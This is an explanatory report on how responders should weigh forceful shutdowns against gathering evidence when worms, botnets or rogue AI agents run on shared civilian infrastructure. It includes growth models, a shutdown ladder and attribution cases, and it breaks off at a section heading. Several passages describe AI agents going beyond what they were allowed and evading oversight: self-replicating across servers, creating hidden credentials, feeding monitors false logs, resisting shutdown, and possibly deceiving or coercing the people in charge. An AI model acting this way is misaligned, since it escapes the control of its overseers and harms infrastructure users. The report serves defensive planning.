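# Forceful and evidence-led responses to automated threats in civilian infrastructure

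## What an automated threat in civilian infrastructure is, and what can be done about one

An automated threat is software that spreads or causes harm without a person directing each step. Computer worms, botnets and AI agents outside their operator's control are examples. Such software often runs on civilian infrastructure, meaning the power, water, telecommunications, cloud and data-centre systems that serve the public. Responses range from suspending an account to bombing a building. Many are forceful interventions, in which an outside party disables or destroys equipment or services without the owner's consent.

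Attacks that rely on AI agents have begun to reach essential services. In November 2026 Switzerland confirmed its first five such attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026); four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. Software controlled by an attacker is in one way easier to deal with than software that nobody controls, since police can arrest the attacker. But the practical difficulty is much the same, because in both cases a hostile program is running on machines that other people need.

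### Three kinds of threat, and what keeps each one running

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. The US government definition, which IADC Lexicon's *Worm* reproduces, stresses that the program is self-contained. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, contrasts it with a virus, which has to attach itself to another program or file to spread. Once released, a worm can spread without further instructions to any machine it can reach that has a flaw it can exploit. Where there are many such machines, a single copy can infect thousands within minutes. Switching off one infected machine does almost nothing to stop the others. IEEE's *Computer worms* puts patching first among the remedies, because worms mostly exploit flaws for which a repair already exists, and adds segmentation, which divides a network so that an infected machine cannot contact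 all the others.

A botnet is a collection of hijacked machines controlled by a remote operator, who picks a target and has thousands of them attack it at once. The machines depend on the operator's commands, so if investigators seize the server that sends those commands, the machines stay infected but go idle. Some operators avoid this weakness by having the machines relay commands to one another, as in the Gameover Zeus botnet, which leaves no single server to seize.

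An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as code, web browsers and online accounts. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025) define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. A rogue AI is a system responsible for such a loss. Gruetzemacher (*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026) prefers a narrower definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The wider definition is more useful here because responders have to choose how much force to use before they know how costly recovery will be.

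An agent's dependencies are harder to list. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, separates the model, which only generates text, from the program around it, which holds the passwords and permissions and turns that text into actions. The two often run on servers belonging to different firms. Cancelling the program's credentials stops the actions, even if the model keeps generating text. An agent that calls a model on the developer's own servers also stops when the developer cuts it off. An agent with its own copy of the model's weights, the files of numbers that encode what a model has learned, doesn't depend on the developer, but it still needs processors, electricity and a network connection. Hardware is a serious constraint for the most capable models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that a rogue frontier system would have to smuggle out or recreate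 its weights and might then need specialised equipment to run them. The same paper predicts that this barrier will fall as self-replication moves to cheaper machines.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this could lead to "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, and the resulting population outlasts the task it was deployed for. No party has the authority to shut down every copy on every host. There is little evidence that agents would replicate unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Those results describe older models under test conditions, and are better evidence of ability than of what a newer agent would do outside a test.

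The three kinds can also merge. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a research prototype that adapts as it spreads. In such a worm, AI makes decisions that human hackers have traditionally made (Page, 2026, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*). Not every expert is alarmed, but a worm that can look for new flaws might keep spreading after the flaw it first exploited is fixed, when an ordinary worm would stop.

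### Why the host matters

Almost all the hardware an automated threat uses also supports other services, so whatever stops the threat may stop those services too. An infected hospital server still holds patient records. A rented server in a data centre shares its building, power feed and network links with the servers of banks, utilities and public agencies.

The connections are not always obvious beforehand. *Booba Ransomware Attack on Water Plant Reveals Monitoring Blind Spot* (Paganini, 2026) describes how ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, spread from a US water plant to local government systems through a gap between two networks. A responder who disconnects one network may likewise find out only afterwards what depended on it.

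Some hosts are also dangerous to stop. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where the running process controls heat and pressure, so an abrupt halt can cause the release the operator feared. Perez also imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and so shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent is right, but the taps would still be dry for days.

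A blunt measure can affect people it was not aimed at. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so, as Perez recounts, it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on July 1. No rogue system was involved, but others lose service in the same way wherever responders cannot separate them from the target.

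Geography complicates the choice, because a shutdown may protect people on one continent while cutting off power or data to people on another. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) notes that US power grid rules do not account for a computing facility whose autonomous activity affects people thousands of miles away.

### Containment, eradication, attribution and collateral damage

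Security teams commonly follow a cycle from the US standards agency NIST: they prepare, detect and analyse, then contain, eradicate and recover, and afterwards review what happened. Containment means stopping a threat from spreading, though it can remain active where responders have confined it. Eradication means removing every working copy.

Force often achieves containment without eradication. Cutting the power stops a program, but a copy on a disk can start again when the power returns. Gruetzemacher, who calls eradication "threat neutralization", warns that lifting containment too early restores the earlier conditions, and that a hostile system might have left dormant copies on other devices. Responders would then have to keep the power or the network off until they had found those copies, and the outage would harm bystanders for all of that time.

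Attribution means establishing what is causing an attack and which person, group or state, if any, is behind it. Some responses don't require it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stopped a break-in by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 before anyone there knew where it came from. A defender can block traffic from an unknown source, but police need an address to carry out a raid, and a military strike requires much more information than that.

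Collateral damage is harm to people, property or services that are not the target of the response. It can be much greater than the original problem. Gruetzemacher expects that a long loss of digital infrastructure could break supply chains and that a loss of power could affect life-support equipment. It therefore makes sense to try reversible measures first, which responders can quickly undo if they turn out to be mistaken. For example, a provider can restore a suspended account in minutes, but not a burnt-out server hall.

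### A ladder of responses

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026), arranges the responses to an out-of-control AI system in six escalating steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The model's developer, or the deployer (the firm that puts the model to use) | The system hides what it is doing, or no one is watching closely enough |
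| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and revocation of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
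| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private firms control the connections, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are untested or fit badly |
| 6. Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The first three steps depend mostly on firms acting on their own systems, and companies are trying to make them faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI has an AI monitor watching its agents and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Consent is more complicated at step 4. An operator may willingly close a whole building, but the tenants have not agreed to it, and for them it is already a forceful intervention.

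Even a successful intervention can leave much of an automated threat running. Perez examines the points where someone can halt an agent and finds a gap at each. If the developer stops the model, instructions it has already issued may still take effect. If the deployer blocks one tool, the agent may switch to another. If a cloud company shuts down the agent's server, the agent can start again elsewhere. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators would need, and it does not recall messages or reverse payments. Perez also used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where the harm was physical or the system was an agent, the main thing missing was the technical means to stop it.

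Gruetzemacher starts from what an advanced AI system needs to keep running and reaches a similar order. Targeted isolation comes first, then shutting down networks and denying computing power, and finally shutting down power and production. At that last step, decision-makers would accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome. The agreement between two separate analyses is some reason to trust the sequence, but it isn't evidence that the later steps would work.

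The ladder fits worms and botnets less well. A worm has no developer who can withdraw it, and it may be in too many buildings for anyone to close them all. Responders to these threats rely more on patching machines, cleaning them remotely and seizing command servers, measures that belong roughly at steps 2 to 5.

A military strike goes one step beyond the ladder of Colgan and colleagues, which ends with cutting off the electricity supply. Armed forces would use physical force, such as explosives, on a government's orders. A strike avoids the problem of backup generators, and it can reach a site abroad whose government refuses to help. It fails if a copy is running elsewhere or if the forces hit the wrong building because of faulty intelligence. It may kill people, and it destroys the neighbours' equipment and probably the evidence.

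Any step that targets a building depends on knowing which building to target. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down data centres as technically fairly simple if the AI system is confined to them, but warns that finding a rogue system could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Colgan and colleagues accept the same limit. They think a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than the authorities can detect it and issue an order.

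Colgan and colleagues argue that the steps of the ladder are not independent safeguards, so we can't assume that they are very unlikely to all fail. The steps before a power cut can fail because the developer will not or cannot act, because the system has turned its own credentials and monitoring against its operators, or because people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all of these failures at once by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so people can be too slow to agree even if the system does not manipulate them.

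### An agent in a shared data centre

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A developer licenses a closed frontier model, one whose weights are not public, to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many unrelated customers keep servers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the hardware.

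Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It extracts payments that look like consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders. The firm's monitoring shows nothing because the agent feeds it false logs.

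Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderate danger, because officials might ignore legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency but would have to weigh them here. In their scenario, monitoring, credential revocation and model shutdown have already failed, and the operator of the building must decide what to do next. Closing the building would stop the agent's computing there, but it would also cut off every other tenant. If one of them hosts a hospital's records, the response would harm the kind of institution it was meant to protect. Meanwhile, the credentials the agent created would keep working until each victim found and cancelled them.

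According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the usual argument for an off switch assumes that people identify the danger in time, that it is in components they can reach, and that interrupting it does not create a greater hazard. In the colocation case, the danger has gone unnoticed for weeks, and the hazard of interruption depends on who rents the neighbouring racks. If the authorities waited, they could learn more about the agent and the tenants, but the agent could use that time to enter more hospitals and utilities. When does quick, forceful action prevent more harm than it causes?

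## How the speed of spread decides whether to wait for evidence

Waiting for evidence does little harm if the threat stays the same size. A botnet that has stopped infecting new machines will be about as dangerous tomorrow as it is today, so investigators can usually take another day. But a worm that doubles every six hours will be sixteen times larger after a day. Whether responders should use force before they are sure therefore depends heavily on how fast the threat grows. Researchers have measured or estimated doubling times ranging from seconds to days.

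### Exponential growth and saturation

Suppose each infected machine infects others at a steady rate. The number of new infections is then proportional to the number of existing ones, and growth is exponential. Its speed is easiest to express as a doubling time, d, the time in which the number of infected machines doubles. Starting from I₀ machines, the number after time t is

I(t) = I₀ × 2^(t/d)

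Growth of this kind has to end, because the worm runs out of machines to infect. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, describe worms with a standard model from epidemiology that allows for this. Let i be the infected share of all vulnerable machines, and β the rate at which one infected machine makes contact with vulnerable ones. Then

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The factor 1 − i is the share not yet infected. At first it is close to 1 and growth is almost purely exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. Later, most contacts reach machines that already have the worm, and growth slows. The result is an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

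i(t) = 1 / (1 + 2^(−(t − T)/d))

T is the moment when half the vulnerable machines have the worm. Fewer than one in a thousand had it ten doubling times earlier. The share climbs from 11% to 89% between three doubling times before T and three after. A worm can therefore look like a minor nuisance for most of its growth, which is a problem for anyone who wants to see serious harm before acting.

### Slammer and the quarantine simulations

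Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software that Microsoft had patched about six months before. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated the worm's growth from the traffic it sent to monitored networks. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second), and within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines. The team counted 74,856 infected addresses, a minimum because a bug in the worm hid some machines from the monitors. Code Red, a 2001 worm, infected far more machines but took 37 minutes to double.

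Slammer was fast because the whole program fitted into a single small packet and needed no reply from its target, so an infected machine could send copies as quickly as its connection allowed. (The team also gives a rate of seven new infections per machine per minute. By the formula above, that would mean a doubling time of about six seconds, but the difference would not have helped anyone trying to stop it by hand.)

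The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone caused flight cancellations, disabled cash machines and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Network operators reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many were blocking the port, or numbered channel, that Slammer used. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team's journal article, concludes that this relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The operators were also lucky that little critical traffic used that port, so blocking it did little harm. Blocking the port for ordinary web traffic could have done more harm than the worm.

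*Internet Quarantine* simulates how quickly defences would have to act against a worm like Code Red, in which 360,000 machines are vulnerable and each infected one tries ten random addresses a second. The idealised version assumes that every uninfected machine receives each warning at the same moment. A defence that blocked the addresses of infected machines kept the worm below 1% of its potential victims over 24 hours, but only if it blocked each one within 20 minutes. An infected machine took about that long, on average, to find its next victim, so a quicker block stopped most machines before they infected another. A defence that recognised the worm's content could take up to two hours, because a single signature stops every copy at once, provided the worm doesn't change its form.

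Faster worms left less time to respond. Against a worm making 100 infection attempts a second, the content filter had to start within 18 minutes to hold the infection to about 10%. At 1,000 attempts a second, it had to start within two minutes. A worm that fast doubles its infections about every eight seconds, much as Slammer did.

These figures assume that everybody takes part. When only the 100 largest networks filtered traffic, the worm making 100 tries a second still reached at least 18% of the vulnerable machines, however quickly the networks reacted, because about 0.3% of the paths between networks stayed open. Filters at the edges of half of all customer networks, more than 5,000 of them, were much less effective than filters at those 100 large networks.

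These past cases involved very simple programs that sent copies of themselves to random addresses. They still show that waiting for human approval is useless against a threat that doubles in seconds, and that even an instant response can fail if it misses a few routes.

### How fast AI-driven threats spread

AI-driven threats have so far spread much more slowly than the Slammer worm, because it takes time to work out how to attack a particular machine and to copy a large model onto it. The evidence for this comes mostly from laboratories.

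The fastest result is in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, where each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In one run, the researchers gave a single prompt to a model on a server in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes. The paper compares this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion.

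That was a chain where each copy made only one more, so it does not give a doubling time. If every copy had kept making others at the same pace, the number would have doubled about once an hour. Real spread would probably be slower. The same model succeeded in only a third of its attempts on the first test target, the targets had simple flaws and no defences, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Outside a laboratory, an agent would first have to find vulnerable servers with suitable processors, which the paper describes as the likely bottleneck. Hourly doubling would also produce over 16 million copies in a day, so the supply of such servers would run out early.

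Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring growth in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. In each of 15 runs, they released a worm driven by a freely available language model into an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days. On average the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, or roughly one every eight hours. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but other copies retried the difficult targets until one got in.

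The growth was linear at first and then slowed. It was never exponential, which matters because most of the case for haste depends on doubling. But a network of 33 machines leaves little room for exponential growth, so we can't infer from this result what would happen on a network of 33,000. The worm may also have spread faster than it would elsewhere, because every machine had at least one planted flaw, none had active defences, and the copies could use a shared pool of processors that a real worm would have had to capture.

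The slowest estimate comes from Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic. They think small models may soon be able to spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes, with a doubling time of days. No small model has managed it yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that a larger open model reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials, while the small ones completed only individual steps. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. The objection is fair, and the doubling time is an estimate rather than a measurement. If it is about right, responders would have days to investigate,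 but there would be no central point at which to stop the spread afterwards.

People have also used AI agents in real intrusions. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign in which an AI system carried out 80–90% of the operations. That figure measures the AI's share of the work, so we can infer little from it about how fast such an intrusion spreads from one victim to the next.

### A rule for acting before the evidence is in

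A simple model can describe the choice between acting and waiting. Responders suspect that an automated threat is running in a facility and will keep spreading until someone stops it. Let p be the probability that they are right, C the collateral harm from using force, such as the harm to other tenants when a data centre closes, and D the extra harm that a real threat would do during an investigation. Assume for now that the investigation always shows whether the threat is real, that responders then use force only if it is, and that force stops it.

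If they act now, they pay C whether or not the threat is real. If they wait, they pay nothing when it turns out to be a false alarm, and C + D when it is real, so the expected cost of waiting is p(C + D). Acting now is better when C is smaller than p(C + D), that is, when

p > C / (C + D)

Waiting saves C whenever the alarm is false, an average saving of (1 − p)C, but it adds an average loss of pD. Decision theorists call the saving the value of information. Once pD exceeds (1 − p)C, responders should stop waiting, even if they are still quite unsure.

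Force seldom prevents all of the extra harm, because copies may be running elsewhere. If it prevents only a share e of D, acting now costs C + p(1 − e)D, and the condition becomes

p > C / (C + eD)

As an example, suppose the harm done so far is one unit, force would do 40 units of harm, and the number of infected machines doubles every six hours. We also assume that harm grows in proportion to that number. In 24 hours the number doubles four times, so total harm rises from 1 to 16 and D is 15. The threshold is then 40/55, or about 73%. In 48 hours the number doubles eight times, so D is 255 and the threshold falls to about 14%.

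| Length of investigation | Extra harm D | Threshold if force prevents all of D | Threshold if force prevents half of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3 | 93% | 96% |
| 24 hours | 15 | 73% | 84% |
| 36 hours | 63 | 39% | 56% |
| 48 hours | 255 | 14% | 24% |

Responders who see an even chance that the threat is real should wait if they can get an answer within a day, but act now if it would take two. The 40 units are only an illustration, but with other values too, a modest difference in how long an investigation takes can reverse the decision when harm doubles.

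The rule compares acting now with acting later, but a third option is never to use force. If an unchecked threat would do less than 40 units of further harm in total, force that does 40 units of harm is a mistake even when everyone is certain about the threat. In the example, the further harm passes 40 units after about 32 hours, so a threat that ran out of machines to spread to before then would never justify closing the building.

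### Where the rule gives the wrong answer

The threshold is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the threat in the example doubled every four hours instead of six, the threshold for a 24-hour wait would be 39%; at eight hours it would be 85%. Responders could easily misjudge the doubling time by two hours, because early counts of infected machines are small and unreliable.

Harm may not grow exponentially. If it rose linearly by one unit every six hours, as the worm in Guan and colleagues' paper did at first, a 48-hour wait would add only 8 units and the threshold would be 83% rather than 14%. Saturation also raises the threshold. Once half of the vulnerable machines are infected, the number infected can at most double, so D cannot exceed 1 and responders should be 98% sure before accepting a loss of 40.

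Slow spread favours waiting, but how strongly depends on how much harm force would do. The agent that Colgan and colleagues imagined in a shared data centre entered a few hundred organisations over several weeks. If it grew exponentially from a single victim over four weeks, it doubled about every three and a half days. If closing the building would do as much harm as the agent has done so far, C is 1, and the threshold is 82% for a one-day investigation and 25% for a week-long one. The authorities could reasonably take a day to find out who the other tenants are, but not a week unless they seriously doubted that the agent was there.

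When a threat spreads very fast, D becomes enormous within minutes, which could justify force on slight suspicion if e did not fall at the same time. An order that takes an hour to carry out would have prevented none of Slammer's spread. With e at zero the threshold is 100%, so even certainty would not justify the order as a way of containing the worm. Human responders gain most from acting quickly when a threat doubles over some hours, which is slow enough for force to arrive in time and fast enough for a lost day to matter. Threats that double in seconds call for automatic defences that people have approved beforehand.

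An investigation can also end without an answer. Suppose it gives one with probability q, and responders use force if they are still unsure at the end. Waiting then avoids needless force less often, and the threshold drops to qC/(qC + D). With an even chance of an answer, the 24-hour threshold in the example falls from 73% to 57%. Responders therefore have more reason to act sooner when investigators don't expect to learn much. This holds only if responders would use force while unsure. If they would do nothing, a failed investigation gives the threat time to grow, and they should consider that before agreeing to wait.

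If forceful action destroys evidence that investigators could have copied first, the value of that evidence, V, counts as a loss from acting now, and the threshold rises to (C + V)/(C + D). With V at 10, the 24-hour threshold rises from 73% to 91%. Delay can also destroy evidence. Moore and colleagues warned in their first Slammer analysis that a worm that stopped after ten minutes and lay dormant might have taken hours or days to identify, and that many of the infected machines might never have been found.

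Irreversible harm is harder to include because the model assumes that all harms can be added up and traded against each other. A patient's death caused by a hospital losing its records differs in kind from a temporary outage. If force could cause such deaths, C rises, and responders have a reason to hold back while the facts are unclear, since they can still use force later but cannot undo it. The threat may also cross a point of no return, for example by placing copies where nobody will find them. If there is a 5% chance of this within 24 hours and the harm would be 1,000 units, D rises by 50 and the threshold falls from 73% to 38%. But both figures are guesses. People can justify bombing a data centre by assuming a large enough catastrophe, or reject it by assuming enough casualties. When the answer depends on one speculative number, the formula does little more than identify which number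 people should be arguing about.

The most useful change to the model is to add an option between force and waiting. Responders can often slow the threat with a minor, reversible measure while they investigate. If a measure that caused 2 units of harm lengthened the doubling time from six hours to twelve, a 48-hour investigation would add 15 units of harm instead of 255. Immediate force would then be better only if the probability that the threat was real exceeded 69%, compared with 14% without the measure.

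*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues and concludes that isolating hosts, revoking credentials, dividing networks and patching would still break the worm's paths. An older measure limits how often a machine may contact new addresses. According to *Internet Quarantine*, this could slow a worm up to tenfold if everybody adopted it, with little effect on most legitimate traffic, although the worm's growth would remain exponential. This limit would do much less against an AI agent that studies one target for hours.

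These measures can themselves do harm. Isolating a hospital's server is not an intermediate option if it does as much harm as closing the building. A measure that slows only the copies responders can see may also lead them to overestimate the time they have gained.

### When to stop gathering evidence

In practice, evidence arrives piece by piece during an investigation, not all at the end as assumed so far. After each piece, responders have to decide whether to act, stand down or keep looking. The theory of such decisions is called sequential testing. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War for problems such as inspecting batches of goods without testing more items than necessary.

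Wald's method compares two hypotheses, here that the threat is real and that the alarm is false. For each new piece of evidence, the investigator estimates how many times more likely it would be if the threat were real than if the alarm were false. Multiplying these ratios together gives a running score. If the score rises above an upper limit, the investigator accepts that the threat is real. If it falls below a lower limit, the investigator accepts that the alarm is false. While the score is between the limits, the investigator keeps gathering evidence.

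The limits depend on the error rates people are willing to accept. Suppose responders will tolerate a 5% chance of using force on a false alarm and a 10% chance of dismissing a real threat. The upper limit is then about 0.90/0.05, or 18, and the lower limit about 0.10/0.95, or 0.11. If each clue is four times as likely when the threat is real, the score goes from 4 to 16 to 64, so the third clue takes it past the upper limit and responders can act. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

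The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. Three alerts from the same monitoring system count as closer to one clue than three, and they provide no evidence if an agent is feeding that system false logs, as in the case Colgan and colleagues describe. No stopping rule can make up for bad data, and how investigators find better evidence is a separate problem.

Responders can also use the running score to update p, the probability in the decision rule. Suppose they begin with a 30% belief that the threat is real, or odds of 3 to 7. One clue of the same strength multiplies the odds by four and raises p to 63%, still below the 73% needed to justify acting without a 24-hour investigation. A second such clue raises p to 87%, so they should act.

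Wald's limits stay fixed because, in the standard problem, each observation adds the same loss as the last. When a threat keeps doubling, each day of waiting does more harm than the one before. In the worked example, a real threat does 16 units of harm in the first 24 hours and another 240 in the next 24. Waiting the second day is justified only if the probability that the threat is real is below 14%. Responders who were right to wait on Monday at a probability of 30% should therefore act on Tuesday at the same probability, even if they have learned nothing in between. This is a reason to set a deadline in advance for any decision to wait.

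Responders who wait will usually learn something, because the rate of spread is itself evidence. If the number of infected machines has barely changed after a day, either the alarm was false or the threat is slower than they feared, and they have time to keep investigating.

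## Finding out what is attacking and who is behind it

Judging whether a threat is real requires evidence, which investigators usually have to collect while the threat is still active. They have to establish what is happening and on which machines, and they may also have to find out who or what is responsible. Defenders can usually block an attack without knowing who or what is behind it, but arrests and military strikes depend on knowing, and finding out has sometimes taken years.

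### From an odd signal to a confirmed attack

Most investigations begin with an anomaly, such as a server sending out large amounts of data at night or an account logging in from two countries at once. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current US guidance, warns that anomalies can be benign or malicious and are usually far too numerous to examine by hand. Software therefore filters them and compares signals from several sources. An analyst reviews what remains, checks it against known false alarms and decides whether to declare an incident.

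The analyst also has to rule out an ordinary fault. This usually means finding what changed just before the trouble began, such as a software update or a failed part, and reversing the change. If the service recovers, an attack becomes much less likely, though an intruder can sometimes cause the same failure.

Several faults at once can look like an attack. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations were rushing to repair flaws it had found, and hasty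 repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the National Security Agency's outage. Large systems fail often enough that several will sometimes fail in the same week by chance. If officials had treated the outages as proof of an attack and disconnected networks, they would have caused more outages.

Once an attack looks likely, investigators copy the evidence before anyone changes it. The most fragile evidence is the contents of a machine's memory, which are lost when the power goes off. They can include passwords, encryption keys and programs that were never saved to disk. NETSCOUT's *Understanding NIST SP 800-61*, a security company's explanation of the NIST guidance, describes a hypothetical team that immediately reboots its infected servers. The team loses this evidence, never finds the root cause and suffers a second attack weeks later.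 It would have done better to disconnect the servers from the network and leave them running. Cutting the power to a whole data centre would erase the same evidence from every server in the building.

Logs last longer than data in a machine's memory, but an intruder who controls the machine can edit the logs on it. NIST therefore recommends constantly copying logs to a small number of separate log servers and recording where each piece of evidence came from. Responders often skip the formal chain of custody, which documents everyone who handled the evidence, because most malware incidents never lead to a prosecution. But that documentation could matter a great deal if a government later had to justify a raid to a court or a strike to its allies.

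Investigators then trace the machines involved. A victim's records show the address that contacted it, and the company that owns the address can say which customer was using it. Often that customer is another victim, whose machine the attacker used as a relay, and the trace starts again from there. Each further step needs the cooperation of an owner or a court, perhaps in another country. Investigators also have to search machines that nobody has reported as infected. NIST warns that if they skip this search or do it superficially, the attack may continue unnoticed on other systems indefinitely.

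### Cutting an intruder off or watching it

Suppose investigators find one compromised server and suspect there are others. Disconnecting it at once stops the activity there but alerts the intruder, which may then delete its traces or stop its activity on the machines they haven't found. If the investigators watch for a few days instead, they may find all the intruder's footholds and close them together, but the intruder has those days to steal more data and spread further.

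NIST advises organisations to weigh quick recovery against the value of observing the attacker, based on factors such as how important the affected systems are, how far the intrusion has got and whether the damage is recoverable. Some organisations study an intruder by redirecting it into a sandbox, which is an isolated environment. NIST says they should discuss this with their lawyers first, and warns that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker could gain more access or reach other systems.

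Watching an intruder makes the most sense when the intruder is a patient human spy who has been inside a network for months and is unlikely to do much more harm in another few days. AI agents can move much faster. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents went from running code in one small part of the company's systems to controlling several clusters (groups of servers) in under 13 hours. Watching for several days would have been a serious mistake in that case.

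Responders can reduce, but not remove, the conflict between investigating an intrusion and stopping it. They can first copy memory and logs from the machines they know are compromised, then block the intruder's path to the most valuable systems and prepare to close every known foothold at the same moment. The intruder may notice the block, but the responders will already have their copies.

### Accident, crime, state attack or uncontrolled AI

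Different culprits leave different evidence, but none of it is conclusive by itself.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fault or accident | The trouble began with an update or a failed part, and reversing the change ends it | An intruder can cause the same failure |
| Criminals | A ransom demand, or stolen data on sale | A state can pose as a gang, as the US and UK governments say Russia did with the NotPetya malware of 2017 |
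| State | Tools, servers and targets match earlier operations, or spies have independent information | Other attackers can reuse the tools or fake the resemblance |
| Uncontrolled AI agent | The developer's or deployer's records show the agent choosing its actions without instructions | A person may have directed it, or the agent may have altered its records |

In February 1998 intruders broke into unclassified US military networks while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, described the intrusions as the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. Within weeks, investigators in a case code-named Solar Sunrise traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California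 and an 18-year-old in Israel who had been coaching them.

The traffic in that case really had passed through the Gulf. Officials misread it because a relay's location is weak evidence of where an attacker is, and because the timing fitted a story they already found plausible. If they had treated their first theory as proof, the United States could have retaliated against Iraq for something teenagers had done.

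Somebody planted false evidence in the malware that hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. During the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018, the malware, later named Olympic Destroyer, spread through the organisers' network and wiped computers, disrupting the Games' website, ticketing and Wi-Fi. Some of its code resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and other features led analysts to suspect China or Russia. The strongest link to Lazarus was a hidden record of the tools used to build the program. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that this record did not match the program, so somebody had copied it from Lazarus malware. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

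Similar code is much weaker evidence of who is behind an attack once investigators allow for forgery. Suppose a particular similarity appears in 60% of attacks by one group and, by coincidence, in 2% of attacks by anyone else. Finding it multiplies the odds that the group is responsible by 30. Now suppose a quarter of the other attackers would fake the similarity. It would then appear in about 27% of their attacks, and finding it would multiply the odds by only about 2.3. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why investigators look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as records from several companies that the attacker could not have reached.

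The organisers' technicians in Pyeongchang worked through the night without waiting to learn who was behind the attack, and had the main systems running again by morning, more than two and a half years before the US charges. They could contain the attack without knowing who was responsible, but retaliation based on the first evidence might have hit North Korea by mistake.

An uncontrolled AI agent is harder to identify because a fast attack with thousands of small steps shows only that software is carrying it out. A criminal or a spy could have started the software and still be directing it. The company running the agent usually has the best evidence that nobody is directing it, but may not know that anything has gone wrong.

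### How two companies discovered the same incident

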